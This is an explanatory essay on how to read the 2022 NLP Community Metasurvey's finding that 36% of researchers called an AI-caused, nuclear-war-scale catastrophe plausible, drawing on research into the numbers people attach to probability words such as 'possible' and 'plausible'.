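# What expert agreement that AI catastrophe is plausible says about probability

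## What the surveys asked and what they found

In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with human language, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of an all-out nuclear war or worse. Journalists have quoted the survey widely. The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, but readers will usually want to know how probable the respondents think such a catastrophe is. No respondent gave a probability, and inferring one from the 36% requires assumptions about what respondents meant by "plausible" and what event they had in mind.

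Suppose five colleagues are waiting for a train, and one says a delay is plausible. A second puts the chance of a delay at 10% and agrees, because she calls anything above 5% plausible. A third puts the chance three times as high, at 30%, but disagrees, because he calls an event plausible only if it is at least as likely as not. The 10% and the 30% are *credences*, the probabilities that people give to a claim. The 5% and the 50% are *thresholds*, the lowest credences at which each person would call an event plausible. If two of the five colleagues agree that a delay is plausible, the *agreement share* is 40%, which is not an estimate of the chance of a delay. The colleagues also need an *event definition* that settles whether a delay means one minute or thirty, and whether it is measured at departure or arrival. For an AI catastrophe, the definition has to cover the size of the disaster,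 its cause and the date by which it must happen.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey behind the 36%, the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022. The idea came from the PhilPapers Surveys, which map the opinions of professional philosophers. The researchers mainly wanted to learn where NLP researchers stand on the field's controversies and whether they know where their colleagues stand; forecasting was secondary. Most of the questionnaire consisted of 32 agree/disagree statements on subjects from anonymous peer review to carbon footprints. Four of them dealt with advanced AI and its largest effects.

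The target group was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. In all, 480 people completed the survey, but the published percentages describe only the 327 who belonged to the target group, about 5% of the 6,323 people eligible. The sample was not random. The team recruited through Twitter, the society's mailing list, flyers at a conference and personal emails, and more than three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow the field. About 58% of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the society's members, while 8% lived in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. Michael and colleagues did not reweight the answers because they had no reliable data on the whole population and too few respondents from the groups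 that responded less. A different set of volunteers could have moved the headline figure for the catastrophe item by several points, since 46% of women and 53% of respondents who described themselves as members of an underrepresented minority agreed with it.

The answer scale had four options: agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. The team left out a neutral option because they wanted respondents to choose a side. According to the instructions, which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) printed in full in the preprint of the same paper, the two weak answers covered views "just barely agreeing or disagreeing", such as "depends, leaning positive/negative". Respondents who could not choose a side could answer that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say.

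Michael and colleagues calculated the 36% by adding the "agree" and "weakly agree" answers and dividing by the number of people who took a side, which leaves out anyone who chose one of the three non-answers. Fewer than 20% of respondents gave a non-answer on any item, so between about 95 and 118 people agreed or weakly agreed, or between 29% and 36% of the 327 respondents.

The paper shows how many of them agreed outright only as bands of colour on a bar, without numbers. It does give a number for one other item, an "NLP winter" within ten years, meaning a fall of at least half in funding and jobs. On that item, 30% agreed fully or weakly, but only 7% chose the full "agree", so more than three quarters of the agreement was weak. If the catastrophe item had split in the same proportions, about 8% of those taking a side would have agreed without qualification. There is no particular reason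 to think it did, and the calculation only shows how far the combined figure can exceed full agreement. Michael and colleagues warn that their totals probably include many people who do not hold the stated opinion strongly.

After each block of items, respondents guessed what percentage of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing from five 20-point bands. Taking each band at its midpoint, the average guess for the catastrophe item was 37%, which was almost exactly right. Guesses on other items were far off. For example, respondents expected 47% to believe that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important NLP problem, but only 17% did. So NLP researchers in 2022 had a fair idea that a sizeable minority of their field would call an AI catastrophe plausible. But they were guessing how colleagues would answer, which doesn't show how probable those colleagues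 thought a catastrophe was.

One cross-tabulation makes it hard to believe that everyone in the 36% who called a catastrophe plausible considered it probable. Of all respondents, 23% agreed both that a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would have a positive effect on the world in future. They make up well over half of the 36%. Michael and colleagues suggest that for many respondents "plausible" did not mean likely, or that they thought the possible benefits large enough to outweigh the risk. Both could be true of the same person. Optimists about NLP's future were still less likely than pessimists to call a catastrophe plausible (32% compared with 60%).

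### The item, part by part

Respondents judged a single statement: that it is "plausible" that, "this century", "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Each part of it leaves something unspecified.

Michael and colleagues did not define "plausible". They acknowledge as a limitation that some respondents may have read it as "possible" and others as "likely", a large difference when the subject is global catastrophe. People vary widely in the figures they attach to the word. The item also contains a second hedge, since respondents judged whether it was plausible that AI decisions *could* cause a catastrophe. A respondent might accept that AI systems could gain that power and still be fairly confident that they will never do such damage.

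The phrase "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" roughly specifies the cause. It seems to exclude a person who deliberately uses AI as a tool to do harm. It sets no minimum level of capability, so it covers both a simple classifier inside a warning system and a future machine that outperforms people at everything. It is also unclear how large a part the decision must play. Respondents' written comments show that they interpreted the phrase differently. Some called the idea of AI causing a nuclear war ridiculous because nobody would ever hand a machine the "big red button". Others thought that in a tense enough political situation, a mistake by an AI system serving as a minor indicator could be enough. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a member of the team, mentions another scenario, in which a system fails on inputs unlike those it was trained on and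 weapons launch as a result. A third group objected to the phrase itself, arguing that AI systems make no decisions because every such "decision" goes back to human choices about training data, design, testing and deployment. Someone who disagreed for that reason may still have thought catastrophe highly probable.

"This century" is the clearest part. It gives the event about 78 years to happen, counting from mid-2022. The survey's NLP winter item shows how much a date can matter. It came in two versions that differed only in the deadline, and 30% agreed when the deadline was ten years away, compared with 62% when it was thirty. So an agreement share of 36% for a catastrophe by 2100 gives little idea of how the same people would have answered about 2030 or 2050.

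The phrase "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" sets a minimum severity without saying whether to measure deaths, economic ruin or the loss of civilization, and respondents had to imagine such a war for themselves. Human extinction would count, but so would a disaster that most people survive. Nuclear war is only a comparison, and the catastrophe need not involve nuclear weapons. The comment about the red button suggests that some respondents thought the question was about nuclear war itself.

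Several respondents also objected to the size of the catastrophe, writing that the comparison was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder one. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% is an underestimate of the share who are "seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI systems". That seems right about concern, but it does not apply to the share who think the catastrophe in the item is plausible. People who rejected the statement because the disaster was too big, but would have accepted a smaller one, properly answered the question they were asked and should not be added to the 36%.

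### Probability words in the other items

Several other items were also predictions, and the team worded them in different ways. A *probability word* is a word or phrase that expresses how probable something is, such as "possible", "plausible" or "likely".

| Prediction | Wording | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation brings change on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | "could plausibly lead to" | 73% | 57% |
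| AI decisions cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | "it is plausible that … could cause" | 36% | 37% |
| Linguistics or cognitive science clearly inspires one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | "it is likely that" | 61% | 42% |
| Industry produces the most-cited papers of the next ten years | "more likely" than academia | 86% | 64% |
| An NLP winter comes within ten years | "I expect" | 30% | 38% |
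| An NLP winter comes within thirty years | "I expect" | 62% | 51% |

Agreement shares in this table do not rank the predictions by probability. Suppose a researcher in 2022 gave the nuclear-scale catastrophe a credence of 10% and an NLP winter within ten years a credence of 40%. She could reasonably agree that the catastrophe was plausible without agreeing that she expected the winter. If many of her colleagues thought as she did, more researchers would agree with the statement about the catastrophe than with the one about the winter, even though they considered the catastrophe much less probable. The 36% and the 30% could have come about in this way, but we cannot tell from the answers whether they did.

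Only the item on industry and academia has something like a fixed threshold. Anyone who agrees that the most-cited papers are "more likely" to come from one than the other must assign that a probability above one half, or very near it. Most people probably apply a similar threshold to "likely" and "I expect", but respondents had to set it themselves.

A fairer comparison is between the two items that use "plausible", which were next to each other in the questionnaire and also share the word "could" and the deadline. If each respondent applied the same threshold to both, anyone who agreed about revolutionary change and disagreed about catastrophe must have given the first a higher credence. With agreement shares of 73% and 36%, that describes at least 37% of respondents, ignoring small differences in who took a side on each item. This shows only which credence was higher for those respondents,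 not how high either was.

### From "plausible" to "could" to "will"

Michael and colleagues gave each item a short bold label for use in their charts. They labeled this one "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", which omits "plausible" and "this century" and shortens the comparison with a war to "nuclear-level". Respondents saw only the full statements, not the labels. An overview chart elsewhere in the paper labels the same item "Catastrophic risk is plausible".

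The first label spread most widely. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual review from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, devoted several pages to the survey and reprinted the labels in its charts. The accompanying text reads "only 36% feel that AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", though the charts state that the bars combine "agree" with "weakly agree". Most of the press worked from this review and also dropped that detail. In Fortune, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023) described the 36% as "warning" of such an outcome, a strong verb for people who may have ticked "weakly agree" on a list of 32 statements. Fox News reported them as saying that AI decisions "could cause" it. Futurism wrote that 36% of researchers "believe that AI could cause" one and credited the survey to Stanford, but correctly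 noted that the figure concerns choices made by AI, not human misuse. The Jerusalem Post treated nuclear catastrophe as the event itself rather than a measure of its severity, and asked how AI could lead to one.

None of these versions is wildly wrong, since they keep the original sentence's "could" and drop only one of its two hedges, "plausible". But "could" alone sounds like a finding about what AI is capable of, and readers no longer see the word that each respondent's answer depended on. The news site IT-Online carried a worse version from the company Atlas VPN, which said that over a third of AI experts believe AI "will cause" such a catastrophe this century. That attributes near certainty to people who may only have leaned towards calling a catastrophe plausible.

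These articles appeared in spring 2023 or later, but the survey had closed in mid-2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described growing concern about language and image models since that release. Michael and colleagues also noted in the 2023 version of their paper that views might have shifted since mid-2022, and pointed to GPT-4. The 36% is not a reliable measure of what NLP researchers think now, let alone AI experts in general. It is still a good example to study because the team published the exact sentence, the instructions, the rule for counting and the respondents' complaints, which give readers much of what they need to interpret the figure.

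## What numbers people attach to "plausible" and "possible"

An expert who agrees that a catastrophe is plausible means that its probability is above her own threshold for the word, so we need to know where people set that threshold. Since the 1960s, intelligence analysts, doctors and psychologists have asked thousands of people to turn probability words into percentages. People agree fairly well about "almost certain" and "likely", but some put "possible" near zero and others near 50%. There is almost no evidence about what numbers people attach to "plausible".

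### How researchers turn words into numbers

Researchers usually give people a list of words and ask what percentage each one stands for. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz tried three versions of this task in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989). They asked people for the single number that best represented an expression, and for the range of numbers that represented it. They also named a probability and asked which expressions suited it. The three methods gave very similar results.

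An average alone can mislead. If half of a group answers 5% and the other half answers 55%, the average is 30%, a number nobody gave. So researchers also report how spread out the answers are. Some give the range containing the middle half or middle 80% of answers. Others give the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an answer and the average.

Someone who says that "possible" stands for 40% is giving the number she finds most typical of the word, not the lowest chance she would call possible. She would probably not object if a friend called a 20% chance of rain possible. Averages from these studies are therefore probably too high to use as thresholds. The reversed task comes closer to measuring a threshold, but Reagan and colleagues offered only multiples of 5%, starting at 5%, so their data can't distinguish a person who would call a 1% chance possible from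 one who would stop at 5%. The difference between 1% and 5% hardly matters for rain, but it is large for a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war.

### Kent's "possible" has no number

In March 1951 the Office of National Estimates at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

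Kent responded with a chart that matched a handful of expressions to bands of odds. He deliberately left "possible" out of the bands, which people who cite the chart often overlook. He wanted analysts to keep the word for events that were neither certain nor impossible, but whose odds they could not estimate further. He wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even one with three legs. Analysts should give the odds when they have evidence about them, as they do for the three-legged horse. When they have none, they should use "possible" so that readers know to plan for the event in case it happens. He also banned adjectives such as "serious" and "distinct" before "possibility". A researcher who thinks that nobody can put odds on an AI catastrophe, but who won't rule one out, could agree with the survey item in Kent's sense. It would be a mistake to ask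 what probability that answer represents, because the researcher hasn't estimated one.

Kent used "possible" without implying any particular odds, but he knew that others used it differently. In everyday speech, he wrote, it often means a low probability, "anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent". Military attachés graded their reports on a scale that placed "possibly true" near the middle, below "probably true" and above "doubtful". Photo interpreters called a site a "possible" missile base, for example, when that was a reasonable reading of the picture and more likely than the alternatives they had considered. Kent thought their "possible" matched his own "probable", which he set at about 75%.

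He listed "conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as synonyms of "possible", and told analysts not to combine them, as in "it might be possible". The item in the survey of NLP researchers combines "plausible" and "could" in the same way. He also noted that "could" can describe a capability, as in a sentence saying that the Soviets could develop a certain radar though there is no evidence that they are doing so. Some respondents may have read the item's "could" that way.

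A widely used University of Illinois web page on probability words wrongly prints Kent's synonyms "could", "may" and "might" next to "probable", at 75%. Kent put them with "possible", to which he gave no odds.

### The first survey

Kent's article appeared alongside David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey of the people who wrote and read such estimates. Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each of the 41 expressions on the main list, respondents picked a number from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, or marked it "not applicable". Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

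"Probably" easily passed the test for agreement, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of the most common answer, 75. "Possibly" failed because only 53% of analysts fell between 40 and 60, although the most common answer was 50. Wark put the significant range of answers at 10 to 80. "Serious possibility", the phrase that had caused the trouble in 1951, did even worse, with answers that had two peaks and ranged from 25 to 95.

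The 50 for "possibly" is less informative than it looks, because when respondents marked several adjacent numbers, Wark recorded the middle of the range. He noted that Kent's view of "possible", which Wark gave as anything from 10 to 90, would have been recorded as 50. An analyst who thought the word meant an even chance would therefore have been recorded the same way as one who thought it could mean almost any chance, though the second would readily call a 15% chance possible and the first might not.

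### What later studies found for "possible" and its relatives

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz compiled 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Most respondents were students, physicians and other medical workers, or science writers. The average probability people assigned to most expressions varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought people might be able to agree on standard values for them. They named "possible" as an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

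*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses the same synthesis as its benchmark for human readers. It puts the synthesis's average for "possible" at about 37% and describes the answers as splitting into a group near zero and a group near 50%. If everyone had answered either 5% or 50%, about seven people in ten would have had to choose 50% to produce that average. The real answers varied more, and in some of the data the middle half spanned as many as 43 percentage points. But the example shows why it is risky to treat 37% as the meaning of "possible", since very few people may have a number close to that in mind.

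More recently, physicians gave similar answers. For *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted* (2021), Ott asked 131 American-trained doctors about 27 words that appear in scientific articles. The average for "possible" was 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The most common answer was 50%, but fewer than a quarter of the doctors gave it. The doctors could answer with a number or a range, and Ott converted each range to its midpoint, as Wark had. Ranges averaged 40% and single numbers 33%. About 8% of the doctors objected to the task, because the words came without context or because they thought such words had little to do with probability.

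Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 members of the public about 23 words and phrases for an article that The Youth Times republished as *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018). Answers for a "real possibility" ran from about 20% to 80%, the same span that Kent had found among his colleagues in 1951. Collins explains in *Words of estimative probability* that the Mauboussins' range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of answers. The equivalent range for "likely" was 55% to 90%.

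The largest set of answers comes from an online quiz by Adam Kucharski, in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order (described on his data page, *CAPphrase*). "Realistic possibility" produced the most disagreement. Thimons (2026) calculated in *Tidy Tuesday* that the median answer was 60%, but a tenth of respondents said 25% or less and a tenth said 80% or more. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* points out that British intelligence reports officially use the phrase to mean 40% to 50%, so the typical reader takes it to mean a higher probability than intended. "Could happen" produced the second most disagreement, with a median of 40%. Most respondents spoke English as their first language, and many were highly educated, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from a poor grasp of the words.

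The table lists the figures for the expressions closest to "plausible". The spreads are not directly comparable because the researchers measured them differently.

| Source | Respondents | Expression | Typical answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wark | 240 analysts | "possibly" | 50% (most common) | 10–80% (significant range) |
| Wark | 240 analysts | "serious possibility" | 60% (higher or lower of two peaks) | 25–95% (significant range) |
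| Mosteller and Youtz | 20 studies | "possible" | 37% (mean) | middle half up to 43 points wide |
| Ott | 131 physicians | "possible" | 35% (mean) | standard deviation of 23 points |
| The Youth Times | 1,700 members of the public | "real possibility" | not given | 20–80% (90% of answers) |
| Thimons | 5,174 quiz-takers | "could happen" | 40% (median) | 15–60% (middle 80%) |
| Thimons | 5,174 quiz-takers | "realistic possibility" | 60% (median) | 25–80% (middle 80%) |

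People agree more about the word "likely". In Kucharski's quiz, the middle 80% of answers for it ran from 60% to 85%, a range less than half as wide as the one for "realistic possibility". In a smaller 2019 survey, reported on the University of Illinois page, Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider asked his social media contacts about 17 phrases. The middle half of the 123 people who replied put "likely" between 65% and 75%. He did not ask about "possible" or "plausible". If the NLP survey had asked whether a catastrophe was likely, we could have guessed most respondents' thresholds fairly well.

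Some of the apparent agreement in all these studies comes from rounding. About 86% of the answers in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey ended in 0 or 5, and more than half of those in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of 10. Fifty is an especially round number, so some people may have chosen it for "possible" partly for that reason, and not because of what the word means to them.

### How much disagreement people expect

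People tend to assume that others use these words as they do. In 1988 Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen asked doctors to give a range for each of 14 phrases that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average the ranges contained less than 65%. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson set auditors the same task with 23 phrases in 1994, and the auditors' ranges contained 56% of their colleagues' interpretations.

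This helps explain why the ambiguity of "plausible" persists from questionnaire to headline. Survey writers, respondents and journalists can each have a definite meaning in mind and see no reason to check it.

The answer options are also ambiguous. In *Quantifying the qualities of language*, Hancock and Volante put numbers on probability expressions and common rating-scale labels, and found that people differed significantly in how they understood them. So two respondents who set the same threshold for "plausible" may still differ over how far above it their credence must be for them to choose "agree" rather than "weakly agree".

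### Why "possible" gets two kinds of answer

Taken literally, "possible" applies to anything with a probability above zero. Kent preferred this meaning and noted that dictionaries almost always list it first. Someone who reads the word this way and has to give a single number can choose a very small one, because any probability above zero qualifies, or 50%, because it is the middle of the range from 0% to 100%. The literal meaning can therefore produce answers in both groups.

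People don't usually take each other so literally in conversation. If a friend says it's possible the restaurant is closed, you assume she has a reason to bring it up, perhaps because she remembers that it used to close on Mondays. She wouldn't normally mention the chance that it has burned down. You also assume that if she thought it was probably closed, she would have said so. Together, these inferences suggest a probability high enough to mention but not high enough to call "likely". People who reason this way would give answers somewhere in the middle of the scale, and their answers would depend on what they think is worth mentioning.

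Respondents to the NLP survey judged a sentence the survey team had written, rather than raising the subject themselves. Some may have asked only whether the sentence was true, and they would naturally have read it literally. Others may have asked whether they would say it to a colleague, and required a higher probability before agreeing. People in these two groups could give opposite answers even if they all put the probability at, say, 2%.

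Of the NLP researchers who took a side, 64% disagreed with the statement. If they had all taken "plausible" to mean "above zero", the only people to disagree would have been those who gave the catastrophe no chance at all or objected to the statement for some other reason. It is hard to believe that nearly two thirds of them thought a catastrophe strictly impossible, so many must have wanted more than a non-zero chance before they would agree. We can't tell from this how much more, and some of the people who agreed may well have applied the literal meaning.

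### "Plausible" itself

None of the studies described so far gives a number for "plausible". Wark did not list it in his results, and it is not in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey or Kucharski's quiz. It is also missing from Ott's survey, which seemed the most likely to include it because scientists use the word so often in their articles. The figures for "possible", "could happen" and "realistic possibility" are therefore stand-ins, and we do not know how good they are.

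A little evidence suggests that "plausible" is a stronger word than "possible". *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading* reports an experiment on how the brain responds to unexpected words. Beforehand, eight people rated 450 short pairs of sentences from 1 to 4 for how plausible they were and, separately, for how possible they were in real life. Of the 150 sentence endings in the final lists that counted as implausible, 45 still scored above the cut-off for being possible, so the raters evidently thought that something could be possible without being plausible.

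That fits ordinary usage. It is possible that a stranger on a train is a royal in disguise, but few people would call it plausible without some further reason. On this evidence, someone's threshold for "plausible" should usually be higher than for "possible". But there were only eight raters, they judged little stories rather than forecasts, and none of them gave a probability. The experiment therefore supports ranking "plausible" above "possible" but doesn't measure the distance between them. That distance may not be one of probability at all, since people often use "plausible" to mean that an explanation is coherent.

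I would be wary of using "realistic possibility" as a substitute for "plausible", and Kent would have rejected the substitution. The phrases seem similar because "realistic", like "plausible", seems to require a believable story. If they worked alike, the median of 60% for "realistic possibility" would suggest that many people who call a catastrophe plausible think it more likely than not.

Adjectives like this caused the confusion he was trying to end, and Kucharski's respondents agreed least about "realistic possibility". Many people who agreed with the NLP item were optimistic, which is another reason for doubt.

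Until someone asks a large group of experts what probability they mean by "plausible", it is safest to try several thresholds and see what changes. A literal reader might call an event plausible at well under 1%. Someone who uses the word for low but noticeable chances might start at 5% or 10%, and someone who hears it as close to "likely" might start at 50%. All three are consistent with what we know about neighboring words, so a conclusion about experts' credences that depends on picking one of them is a guess.

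### When the event is a catastrophe

Most of these studies present words on their own or in sentences about everyday matters. A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is far worse than the usual examples, and nothing like it has happened before. Both facts may change the number people attach to a word.

Most of the research on serious outcomes uses medical examples. People tend to read words like "possibly" as a higher probability when a doctor applies them to a grave illness than to a minor one. One explanation is that patients assume the doctor is softening bad news and correct for it. In 1990 Elke Weber and Denis Hilton examined this effect along with the influence of the base rate, which is how often such events happen. The two are hard to separate because grave illnesses are usually rarer than minor ones, and people read a probability word as a lower number when it describes something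 rare. Rarity can therefore hide the effect of severity. In 2011 Adam Harris and Adam Corner ran three experiments in which they changed how bad an outcome was without changing how common it would seem. Participants still gave higher numbers for the severe outcomes.

The severity of an AI catastrophe should raise the number that a reader attaches to "plausible", and the lack of any precedent should lower it. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for an event this extreme.

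Older findings suggest that context matters less than this. Wark tested some of his expressions both alone and in sentences from real intelligence documents, and the most common answers differed by no more than 10 points. For "possible", the most common answer was 50 both times. Mosteller and Youtz also described the effects of context as mild. These results may still be compatible with the later experiments. Wark used only one sentence for each expression and did not set out to compare terrible outcomes with harmless ones, so he could easily have missed an effect of severity.

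It is also unclear whether the severity effect would raise or lower the share of respondents who agree. In the medical studies, people interpret a word that someone else chose. If survey respondents do the same, they will read "a catastrophe is plausible" as a strong claim and agree only if their credence is high, which would lower the share. But people who choose their own words may set a lower threshold for severe outcomes than for mild ones. An engineer who sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse has good reason to say that a collapse is possible, but she might not mention a 1% chance that the paint will peel. Respondents who think like the engineer would agree at a lower credence, which would raise the share. I know of no experiment that has compared these two effects using the word "plausible".

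### What "can" happen

Research on which outcomes people describe as possible gives some support to the engineer's way of speaking. The usual method is to ask people what percentage "possible" stands for. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) contrasts this with asking people to match words to outcomes. For example, people might see a chart of how long a batch of laptop batteries lasted, in which most ran for about three hours, a few stopped after two and a few kept going for four. They are then asked to complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours." With charts of this shape, people tend to choose the top of the range for "possible" and the bottom for "certain".

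Only a few batteries last four hours, the top of the range, so people are calling something possible when its probability is perhaps 5%, far below the 35% to 50% they give when asked for a number. This use is reasonable because, although three hours is possible too, a buyer learns more from hearing the most she can hope for. The two methods conflict only if we expect "possible" to have one number. People name a middling figure when asked to translate the word, but pick an extreme outcome when they use it to describe a range.

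Teigen and Petra Filkuková found a related gap with the verb "can", also in 2013. People used it for extreme outcomes, but other people took it to mean that those outcomes were probable. The survey item used "could" for a disaster as bad as nuclear war, which is at the extreme end of what AI might do this century. Researchers may have agreed that it could happen in the way people say a battery can last four hours, meaning that this is the extreme, and newspaper readers may have concluded that the researchers thought it fairly likely.

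### What readers already believe

A reader's own opinion of a claim can also affect what probability she thinks someone else's words express. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this with 14 expressions of uncertainty in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They first showed 94 people sentences about strangers, such as one saying that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked what probability Maria gave to the claim. Participants knew nothing about the boss's pets, so their own beliefs could hardly affect their answers. The researchers then used general-knowledge claims, some true and some false, about which people already had opinions.

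People's prior beliefs had only a small effect on the numbers they attached to these words. A participant's answer had a 17.6% chance of matching that of a randomly chosen person from the first experiment when the claims were about strangers, and a 16.7% chance when they were about general knowledge. Participants also gave somewhat higher numbers when the claim was true. So someone who finds an AI catastrophe absurd may take an expert's "plausible" to mean a slightly lower probability than someone who expects one would, but this effect looks minor compared with the ordinary disagreement about what such words mean.

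Belem and colleagues asked people to report another person's credence without letting their own influence the answer. Experts answering a survey are supposed to report their own credence, so the problem does not arise for them in this form.

### Why a language model is a poor translator

Research gives two reasons not to ask a chatbot what probability "plausible" stands for and use its answer to convert a survey result. In a test published in August 2026, Petridis and colleagues gave 11 probability expressions to 19 language models from six developers, including versions of Claude and GPT-5. Each model rated each expression ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. For most expressions, the models came close to the human averages in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. The models also disagreed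 with each other more about this word than about any other.

Someone who relied on a typical model would therefore get a number 14 points above the human average, which itself combines two very different groups. The instructions may have contributed to the gap, since they described 50 as the point where an event is equally likely to happen or not. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation as well as a number, several of the leading models gave much more varied answers for "possible", but stayed consistent on nearly every other word. A reader who saw only one answer from one of these models would not see that variation. The test did not include "plausible", so we don't know whether the models would do better or worse with it.

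The second reason is that models' own beliefs affect their translations far more than people's do. When Belem and colleagues gave the general-knowledge task to ten earlier models, the six best ones estimated the speaker's credence as 7 points lower on average when the claim was false than when it was true. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. A model with a firm view about AI catastrophe could therefore return a number that reflects its own view rather than the experts'. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 differed significantly from Fagen-Ulmschneider's 123 respondents on 12 of 17 expressions, even though most of those were expressions on which people largely agree. Newer models do better on such expressions, but no model can recover a threshold that the respondents never stated.

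## Meanings of "plausible" that are not probabilities

Asking what probability "plausible" stands for makes sense only if people use the word to report a rough probability, and some say they don't. When they call an event plausible, they may mean that they can picture it, that it is a serious candidate among the alternatives, that the evidence does not rule it out, or that someone can explain how it would happen. An expert who uses the word in one of these ways may also assign the event a probability, but she doesn't choose the word on that basis, so she has no minimum probability for calling an event plausible.

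### Scenarios that come to mind

In a short online post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he thinks words like "plausible" describe the state of a person's reasoning, which often has little to do with probabilities, though he considers probabilities the right tool for making decisions. In his simple model, people reason with strong constraints that rule out some futures, such as the claim that any widely deployed AI with general intelligence will have a massive impact. They also have a loose collection of scenarios that they naturally imagine and would find about equally unsurprising.

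On Shah's account, an event is plausible if it is one of the scenarios a person has imagined. It is possible if it isn't among them but breaks no strong constraint, and implausible if it does break one. Someone planning a drive to the airport might imagine light traffic, heavy traffic and a long line at security, so she would call all three plausible. If she hadn't thought of a burst tire, she would still call it possible. She would call covering thirty miles in two minutes implausible. She can sort these events without estimating any probabilities. Shah adds that people sometimes call an event possible even though it breaks a constraint, because they accept that the constraint could be wrong.

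To turn "plausible" into a number, Shah has to estimate how many scenarios his collection contains, allow for the chance that his whole picture of the world is mistaken, and decide how far to defer to other people. The first step alone can change the number a great deal. If a researcher gives a total probability of 80% to 20 imagined futures, they average 4% each. If she imagines the century in finer detail and divides the same 80% among 200 futures, they average 0.4%, though each is still plausible in Shah's sense.

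He also has to correct for the fact that every extra condition in a story makes it less probable, often without making it feel more surprising. A route to catastrophe with five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, has a probability of about 17%. With ten such steps, the probability is below 3%, though a reader may find the longer story just as easy to picture.

A merely possible event can be more probable than a plausible one. One researcher may be unable to picture any particular route to an AI catastrophe, but suspect there are many she hasn't thought of, and put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. Her colleague may picture one route vividly and put the probability at 1%. If both follow Shah's definitions, only the colleague will agree that a catastrophe is plausible.

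On this account, 36% of the researchers who took a side in the NLP survey could readily picture AI decisions leading to a catastrophe on that scale. Some of the written comments fit this account. Respondents who thought nobody would ever hand a machine the "big red button" were citing a constraint, while those who described an AI system's mistake during a political crisis had a scenario in mind. If so, a widely read story about such a crisis could raise the share who agree without changing anyone's opinion of the odds.

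Shah's account also weakens the comparison between the survey's two "plausible" items, because that comparison assumes each respondent applied the same threshold to both. If respondents were reporting what they could imagine, the difference between 73% and 36% shows only that more of them could imagine an economic upheaval than a disaster.

Shah said he was describing how his own mind works, and nobody has measured how many people use the words his way. His model also doesn't fit the survey's answer scale perfectly, because it puts a scenario either in the collection or outside it, while respondents could choose "weakly agree". But anyone who could picture a catastrophe only with some effort might well have chosen that option.

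### Contenders among the alternatives

A different account of "plausible" compares an event with its alternatives. It came out of an argument in the LessWrong comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Branwen, 2022), a short story about an AI takeover. One reader dismissed the story's many links as a "Gish gallop", the debating trick of overwhelming an opponent with weak arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, began his reply with "Plausible, but" and asked for examples. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought this meant that Habryka gave the accusation a probability above 50%. Habryka's figure was about 1%, and he had meant only that the hypothesis was worth thinking about.

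Bensinger said he generally used "plausible" for a chance of at least about 10%. Later in the thread he offered a definition that set no minimum probability for the word. He would call a hypothesis probable if its probability was above 50%, and plausible if it was clearly in the running to become probable.

He illustrated this with an urn of 100 numbered balls. It is plausible that he will draw ball 23, although the chance is only 1%, because no other ball has a better chance. In a second urn, 33 balls are cyan, 33 are magenta, 33 are yellow and one is black. The chance of drawing the black ball is also 1%, but he wouldn't normally call it plausible, because he is now sorting the balls by color and each of the other colors has a 33% chance.

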